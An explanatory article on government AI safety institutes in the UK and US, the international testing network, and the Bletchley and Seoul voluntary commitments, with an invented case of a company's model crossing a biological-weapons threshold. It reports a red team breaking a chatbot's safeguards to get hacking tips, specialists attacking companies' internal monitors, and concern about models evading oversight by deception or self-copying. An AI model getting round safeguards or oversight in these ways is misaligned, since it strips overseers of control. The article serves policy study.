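# Government AI safety institutes and voluntary safety agreements with AI companies

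## How governments came to test AI companies' models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without the powers of a regulator. The UK launched the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own that month. Eleven other countries and the European Union have since set up institutes or given the job to an existing office. Most of the testing happens because AI companies agree to it, and neither the British nor the American institute can stop a company from releasing a model. The companies also made public promises about safety at international summits at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

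### Why governments wanted a view of their own

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The newest versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that conventional tools perform a specific task, whereas frontier AI can serve many purposes. This makes its risks hard to determine. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can check whether it reads them correctly, but the maker of a frontier model cannot list beforehand everything that people will ask of it. Some of the model's skills can also be used for both good and harm, such as finding flaws in software, which can help people repair them or help thieves exploit them.

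In 2023 the companies had nearly all the detailed knowledge of these skills. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow, wrote in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA that governments are reluctant to take the companies' word for how safe a model is, or to rely on secret American assessments. Granados Hernández adds that national institutes have access to security information that the companies lack. Testers need such information to assess the worst cases, such as whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would really help a poisoner. They have to know which steps are difficult in practice, and the people who know this best tend to work for governments and cannot freely share it with a software firm.

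Britain had a further reason to test models. The Commons committee noted that firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading ones. A team of skilled testers gave ministers at least some knowledge of products whose makers they could not easily control.

In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited Britain's first factory inspectors as a precedent (Narayan, 2026). He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that laws need institutions with expertise behind them. The parallel is imperfect because the Factory Act gave the inspectors a right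 to enter the mills, and the UK's testers have no such right at AI companies.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or check whether it stays within its instructions during a long task. If an outside body runs the evaluation before the company releases the model, it counts as pre-deployment testing.

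Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters that block certain answers. Testers have to assess a model's abilities separately from its safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain an attack may still have the information needed to carry it out. Developers therefore frequently give the US institute versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026. A separate test on the version meant for the public then measures how well the safeguards work.

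Third-party assurance is an outside body's judgement of whether a company's safety claims are true and its controls work, based on evidence beyond tests of the model. Auditing is the usual word for the work behind this judgement.

The UK institute's red team, a group that simulates attacks, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking tips out of it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team's leader, Xander Davies, said that the testers share such results with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. The red team's work is testing, because its evidence consists of what people typed and what the model answered. An auditor would instead start from one of the company's claims, such as that it repairs such holes within a week and bans accounts that exploit them. To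 check this, the auditor would read repair logs and account records, and ask whether the managers who approved the release had seen the red team's findings. A company whose model did well in the test could still fail the audit, for instance because its staff used an unprotected copy internally and nobody monitored what they did with it.

### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. Its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to the technology news site eWeek, though its remit later narrowed. The institute recruited from the companies it would test. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance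 team.

The Biden administration placed the American institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate industry. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) summarizes the institute's task as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them.

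Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14 that the UK's institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

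Accounts differ on how much this changed. eWeek called it a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's account is more accurate on bias, since ministers explicitly removed the subject from the institute's focus. But the institute has continued to work on the danger that people might lose control of AI systems. A ministerial statement of February 24, 2025 (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025) warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The AI Security Institute's listed research areas still include alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), the control of systems that do not, and the ability of models to copy themselves or evade oversight.

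That research now reaches the prime minister. On November 29, 2026, AISI wrote to Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026), the MP who chairs the business committee, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

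The American change went further. On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, help companies develop voluntary standards, and evaluate AI from rival countries for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That last job is strange for a testing laboratory, and AISI has no equivalent.

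Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, read the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's list of tasks largely supports this reading of the center's priorities. The list also limits the center's attention to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which seems to leave less room for the loss-of-control questions that AISI studies. But CAISI kept testing models. It stayed inside NIST, kept the power to make voluntary agreements with developers, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

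AISI reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, a number Narayan repeated in October 2026, and £66 million in funding per financial year. It also reports priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government did not say how many years this sum covers, so it cannot be compared directly with the annual figure. NIST's May 2026 announcement gives the number of CAISI's evaluations but not its staff numbers or budget.

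AISI has also moved closer to the centre of government. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 Burnham redistributed that department's functions and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In November he offered the institute's expertise to AI companies, for independent evaluations of their models, and to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

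### Other institutes and the international network

Ten governments and their testing bodies belong to a network that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members launched it in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit that May. The founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States, and membership has not changed since. Granados Hernández reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also established institutes, but none of them is in the network.

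At the launch, the members chose four areas of work, which ANSA's *International network of AI safety institutes makes debut* (2024) listed as research, testing, guidance and inclusion. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator.

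As its name suggests, the network works on testing methods. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because one allowed it more time to reason, gave it better tools or marked its answers more strictly. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose tests, how to make results comparable, and how to draw out a model's best performance, since a dangerous model can look harmless if testers don't try hard enough. The members wrote it mainly for third-party evaluators, the private and non-profit groups that also test models.

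Individual institutes have taken on narrower problems. Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote about testing whole AI systems in realistic settings rather than models alone. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can about their methods while withholding details that would help an attacker. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advised evaluators with little time and computing power to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

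### Who can compel a company

Of these bodies, only the European Union's AI Office can enforce a law, the EU's AI Act, against companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, while AISI and CAISI depend on the companies' consent.

The Commons committee wrote that Britain's AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In practice, AISI has often had good access. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only body outside the United States that it allowed to assess the model's safety, according to Granados Hernández, and the institute published its evaluation within a week. British law did not require Anthropic to give AISI this access.

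In the United States, CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a voluntary government review of certain models with strong hacking abilities before their release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in its summary that the order expressly disclaims any intent to require licensing or preclearance.

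People who want outside checks on frontier models disagree about who should carry them out and how much legal force they should have. Some would keep the present method, in which technical institutes such as AISI and CAISI test models with the companies' consent. Others would put national security agencies in charge, arguing that the gravest risks depend on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking. The White House Accord relies on self-regulation, in which companies set their own safety rules and independent auditors check whether they follow them. Others still, including the Commons committee, want laws that give public authorities the right to examine models and the power to halt a release.

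## What the Bletchley and Seoul commitments say

Much of this disagreement depends on what companies have already promised. Ministers and journalists have sometimes described the promises made at Bletchley (November 2023) and Seoul (May 2024) as firmer than they are, so the exact wording matters.

### Three sets of documents from Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration is an agreement between governments, and no company signed it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it at the summit, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also states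 that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

In the Bletchley Declaration's mild wording, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability". They don't ask any company to show its models to anyone, and each country may follow its own approach, depending on its circumstances and laws. Still, the United States and China accepted the same description of the danger, which was a real achievement.

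Testing came up the next day, in a smaller meeting without China. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The British chair recorded the result in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models developed in their countries, and the participants agreed that these tests should happen before and after release. Governments also "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in their own ability to test. The statement makes developers responsible for devising and running safety tests, but no company promises in it to hand over an unreleased model.

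That promise appears instead in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). According to the summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next versions of their models. The UK also welcomed commitments from companies at the summit to let its new institute test models before deployment. This is much firmer, but it is the host's account of what the companies said, and it doesn't specify which companies made the commitment, how long the testers would have or what access they would get.

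Rishi Sunak called the result a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). In the same press release, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic praised the new institute, but neither mentioned giving it a model before release. The documents were easy to mix up. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) attributed the companies' promise of access to the Bletchley Declaration. The vagueness also made it harder to settle later complaints that companies had withheld access, such as the one in the Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

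The companies' own safety policies came out on October 27, 2023, a few days before the summit. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, had asked leading developers to describe their practices in nine areas, including security, misuse and the labelling of AI-generated material. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI responded at first, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists Inflection as a seventh. Each company wrote its own policy, so there was no common text to sign. The government published a list of good practices alongside the policies, which its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) described as a point of reference and not "policy that must be enacted".

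In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (2023), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the first six policies with the government's 42 recommended practices. They gave two points for a practice that a policy clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the available points, and Meta lowest, with 48%. The scores don't measure whether the companies followed their policies.

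The reviewers also found that only Anthropic had published a policy for what the government called responsible capability scaling. Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for, and at what level it will slow down or pause until it has better protections. Some participants at Bletchley wanted governments to apply a tougher version. The chair's summary records a suggestion that models might have to pass through "gates" before release, and be presumed dangerous until proven otherwise. Several participants also said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. At Seoul, the companies agreed to set up similar gates, but each company would design and operate its own.

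### Who signed at Seoul

All signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, accept the same text. The British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, that 16 companies had agreed to them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China).

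On February 7, 2025, the UK government added four more companies to the list: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported the update, which came just before the next summit, in Paris. The list still had 20 companies that December.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are not among the signatories. MLex pointed out that Alibaba and Tencent had backed both MiniMax and Zhipu.ai, which did sign. Weeks before the February update, DeepSeek had released a capable model that anyone could use for free. Its absence matters because a signatory that holds back a dangerous model protects the public much less if a company outside the agreement releases one that is just as capable.

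The Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate document with a similar name, came out on May 22. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) lists 14 original signatories, including Adobe, Kakao, LG AI Research and Salesforce. Cisco joined that August. The signatories promised to support safety research, manage risks, work with small firms and help spread the benefits of AI. The pledge mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with approval, but a company that signed only the pledge has not promised to set risk thresholds or to hold back a dangerous model.

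### The commitments, clause by clause

The 16 original signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. This is the easiest promise to check, because it has a deadline and anyone can see whether the document exists. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, sets out eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

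A list of existing good practices comes before these. The companies affirm that they will have staff and outsiders attack their models to find severe threats. They will invest in protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They will also encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They promise to research risks to society and to work on the world's greatest challenges. They promise only to "work toward" sharing information.

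The first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively, has five commitments. Under the first, companies will assess a model's risks throughout its life. They must do this before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. They should consider the model's capabilities, how people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by their own staff, independent testers and governments. The commitment does not require companies to arrange outside evaluations or to give a government institute access.

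The second commitment concerns risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk that require further safety measures or a halt. Companies will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and will monitor how close their models come to them. They should explain how they chose each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds should also be consistent with international agreements that bind the company's home government. Trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", should help define the thresholds, but the companies make the final choice. Infosecurity Magazine described the result as "specific agreed-upon thresholds", which overstates the governments' role.

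"Home government" means the government of the country where a company is headquartered. For OpenAI and Google, that is the US government. The UK helped write the commitments, but they give AISI no special standing with American companies. AISI could take part as an independent tester, or as another body that the US government considers appropriate.

The thresholds the companies chose for biological weapons show how much discretion they have. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, collected them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. OpenAI asked whether it gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The same model could plausibly cross Anthropic's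 threshold but not Meta's, for instance if another company's product already offered the same help.

Under the third commitment, companies will explain how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves and protecting the weights of unreleased models. The commitment sets no standard for either measure. A company must have a plan for securing its weights, but the plan need not be strong enough to stop, for example, a foreign intelligence service.

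In the fourth commitment, companies agree to set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. This is the strongest promise in the document and might be very expensive to honour, but each company judges for itself whether the condition applies.

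The commitments allow a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities if the company concludes that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Donelan went further in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), describing thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models".

The fifth commitment is to keep investing in all of this, including better ways to assess risks and check whether mitigations work, though the text sets no minimum spending. Companies will also contribute to emerging best practice and take account of it.

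The second outcome, that companies are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely, has a single commitment. Companies will adhere to the five promises above and assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to do so. The accountability is internal, so a company could meet this commitment by giving a senior manager the job and a budget, with no outsider checking the manager's work.

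The third outcome is that companies are "appropriately transparent" to outsiders. They will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, but may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Some secrecy makes sense, but the company decides what to withhold, and people who might object can't see what is missing.

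Under the last commitment, companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public help assess their models' risks, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company that involves no outsiders in checking its adherence can comply by saying so.

The Seoul commitments allow companies' approaches to "evolve" if the companies publicly explain what changed and why. The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. They may therefore stop applying to a model when better ones arrive, even though it keeps any dangerous abilities it had.

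Opinions of the commitments varied at the time. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quoted Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety. He welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop, whom Infosecurity Magazine interviewed, called them "a classic case of empty promises" and complained that the principles were vague. His complaint is fair in one respect, because the text doesn't say how much danger should stop a release. But the text is quite specific about what a framework must contain, so critics can hold a company to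 those requirements.

### An invented model crosses a threshold

Suppose an American company called Larkfield signed the Seoul commitments and published its framework on time. Under the framework, a model crosses the biological threshold if it significantly helps someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Larkfield is now training a model called Larkfield 3.

Suppose engineers at Larkfield notice halfway through training that their model is unusually good at biology. Larkfield may test it at once or decide that a test is not yet appropriate, but it has to assess the risk before release. The Seoul text doesn't prescribe a method, so Larkfield could use a written quiz or a long laboratory trial.

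Larkfield chooses a trial with a harmless organism. Graduates using only the internet complete 8 of 20 difficult steps on average, while those who also have Larkfield 3 complete 14. Larkfield has to decide whether six extra steps count as significant help. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text doesn't require a number or specify who should assess this. A company in a hurry might argue that six steps are not enough, but Larkfield accepts that its model has crossed the threshold.

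Larkfield then has to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. It has also affirmed that it uses external red-teaming, so it should let some outsiders attack the model. It can choose who they are, how many days they get and which version they test. The commitments give neither CAISI nor AISI a right to take part in the testing.

Next, Larkfield trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter. In the company's own test, these safeguards stop 97 of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. The model still has its knowledge of biology, however, and the text is ambiguous about whether Larkfield may release it. Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, but they promise to keep *risks* below it. On a strict reading, a capability threshold stays crossed however good the safeguards are, so Larkfield could never release the model. The more natural reading, which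 also fits the frameworks METR describes, is that crossing the threshold triggers stronger safeguards. Larkfield must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

If the outside testers break through the filter in an afternoon and advise against release, Larkfield should consider their finding. It may honestly conclude that real attackers would lack the testers' skill, in which case it can release the model without violating the text of the Seoul commitments. If it agrees with the testers, it must hold the model back until it has better safeguards. The commitments constrain Larkfield most in this second case, because it has said publicly that it will not release a model when it believes the risk is above the threshold.

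The text is less clear about what Larkfield may do with the model internally. Larkfield might want to keep training it while working on the filter, or let its own engineers use it to write software. The text restricts both development and deployment but doesn't define either word, so it is unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. Larkfield could also say that a better filter is only months away, so this isn't a case where mitigations "cannot be applied", and the promise to give up on the model entirely doesn't apply yet.

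Larkfield could also rewrite its threshold so that a model crosses it only if it enables a novice to make a weapon without any other expert help, which Larkfield 3 does not do. It would have to publish the change and its reasons, but it would not have to wait, ask anyone's permission or show that the new threshold is as safe as the old one.

Larkfield must also be open about how it carried out its commitments, though it could reasonably leave out details of the biology trial. The text doesn't require it to announce by any date that the model crossed the threshold. If it releases the model in violation of its own framework, neither the other signatories nor the two host governments have any remedy under the agreement. Journalists and researchers could compare its conduct with its framework if enough information became public.

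### The governments' plan for shared thresholds

Larkfield would have had less freedom if governments had agreed on thresholds of their own. They set out to do so on May 22, 2024, the day after the companies signed. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the discussions but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, but Mexico joined. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) described the signatories to most of the Seoul statements as Western-allied democracies. That description fits the declaration that the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed at Seoul, but the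 ministers' list also includes Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates.

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without proper mitigations. One of their two main examples of abilities that could create such risks was giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

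These examples describe kinds of danger but don't specify how much help or deception would be too much. The ministers left that for later, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They had agreed to try to produce proposals but not to adopt any, although the UK's press release called this an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds".

Shared thresholds could have reduced the companies' discretion under their commitments. If governments had agreed, for example, on how much a model must improve a novice's success in a standard trial before it counts as dangerous, Larkfield could not have redefined "significant help" without departing from a public standard. Agreeing on such a figure would have been difficult because governments would have needed comparable tests and some of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret.

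The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce the thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its scope to innovation and economic opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the summit, but participating organisations presented these in hotels around the city, outside the official programme. According to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, the final statement was more modest than those from Bletchley and Seoul, and neither the United States nor the UK supported it.

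Thresholds became part of rules for companies during 2025. METR notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk, and that a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds. Companies still do much of the defining under both.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the ministers' plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traced the summits' shift in focus from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's real-world impact. The New Delhi declaration had far more supporters than the Seoul statement, and they included the United States, the UK and China. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 countries and international organisations. But the declaration doesn't mention risk thresholds, frontier models or testing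 before release. Its security section recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a voluntary collection of technical tools and best practices.

Leading developers and several Indian firms made new promises in New Delhi, on different subjects. They agreed to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI companies have neglected, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili could improve safety somewhat, since safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages, but it doesn't help anyone decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

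Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan that having "any commitments at all" was a good sign, and hoped that they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was less satisfied, saying that people had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. The American position made a revival of the ministers' plan less likely. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised global oversight of AI in his speech at the summit.

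## The case for testing by agreement between companies and governments

Governments never settled on shared thresholds, so the British and American institutes deal with AI companies one at a time, through voluntary agreements. The institutes and their partner companies think this way of testing models has its own merits. They say companies give testers deeper access when they are willing than when the law compels them, and governments bring expertise and secret information that companies lack. They also expect testing methods to change faster than rules could.

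### What consent is supposed to bring

A law that requires companies to submit their models must specify what they hand over, and their lawyers can read that requirement narrowly. A company that hopes to learn from a test may offer things legislators would not have thought to list. For instance, AISI reports that in 2025 it tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning behaviour its makers did not intend. In 2026, AISI specialists attacked AI companies' internal monitors, the systems that track what a company's own AI is doing.

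These examples show how much a company may volunteer, but not that a legal demand would bring less. Neither institute has the power to make such a demand, and a law could still let companies offer more than the minimum. Voluntary testing can also fail for reasons outside a company's control. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that AISI regained access after 17 days.

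When Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and AISI in May 2026, it argued in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with.

This is a good reason for governments to test models, but it has little bearing on whether the tests should be voluntary, because a regulator that employed the same experts would know the same secrets. Companies might plausibly speak less freely to a body that could fine them for what it learned, which would favor voluntary testing, but this is equally untested.

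The argument about changing methods has better evidence. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, called the science "too nascent" for outside tests to certify a model as safe. A law that made release conditional on passing a test would need something close to such a certificate. Tests also go out of date. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company network before April 2026, and by December two models had solved a far harder one. AISI also found that the usual caps on an AI agent's computing power were distorting test results, because agents with higher caps solved harder tasks.

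If a legislature had required the easier simulation by law at the start of 2026, the law would have been obsolete within the year. A legislature could instead give testers a right of access and let them choose the tests. The speed of change is therefore a much stronger argument against detailed rules than against legal powers.

Companies have their own reasons to volunteer. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) suggested that companies that take part help define what "safe AI" means for national security. Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told the publication that participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. The tests can still be worthwhile, but these motives suggest that a company's enthusiasm might fade if the tests began to reduce its sales.

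### The agreements

On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements, a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. NIST updated the page on February 4, 2025, which may be why some reports misdate the agreements.

Under each memorandum, the institute would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The two sides would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the memoranda are not legally binding. A company could therefore stop sending models without breaking the law.

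On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement left out the contract terms. In 2024 NIST had written about safety risks and how to mitigate them, but now it wrote about national security and wanted the agreements to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". It still hoped that companies would improve their products after a test, and called these improvements voluntary.

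SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part, but its list of five companies leaves out Meta, which signed the Seoul commitments. SecureWorld also pointed out that CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, so a future administration could presumably close it without asking Congress, and the agreements would lose one of their parties.

NIST has since renamed CAISI to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes almost the same tasks Lutnick set out in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center still works through voluntary agreements.

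AISI started earlier, and had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. It now has partnerships that differ in scope. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In February 2026 it began working with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, on the security and social effects of voice AI.

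Microsoft's agreements with AISI and the American CAISI came out on the same day. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards, along with research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. Microsoft's description of the CAISI agreement includes no equivalent to the chatbot research. The company is working with CAISI on adversarial assessments, in which testers deliberately look for misuse and unexpected behaviour. Microsoft compared these to stress tests of a car's airbags and brakes.

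### A test from start to finish

AISI's *Early lessons* describes in detail how a test runs. The institute has changed many of its tools since 2024, but the basic order of work it describes is still a good guide.

Testers first have to decide which models are worth testing. AISI looks for those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It judges this partly by how much computing power a company used in training, because models trained with more tend to be more capable. AISI admitted that this rule could miss other kinds of risky systems, and it has since studied specialised biological models too.

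The company then gives the testers access to the model, before release if it has agreed to that. AISI would ideally test a model repeatedly, starting when it first overtakes the previous best model during training. It would test again after release if the company connected the model to a new tool, such as web search, or let customers retrain it. Outsiders can also make earlier results outdated by discovering a new way to improve an old model's performance.

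Ideally the testers also get a version of the model with reduced safeguards. If they test only the public version, they can't easily tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or that they failed to get past its refusals.

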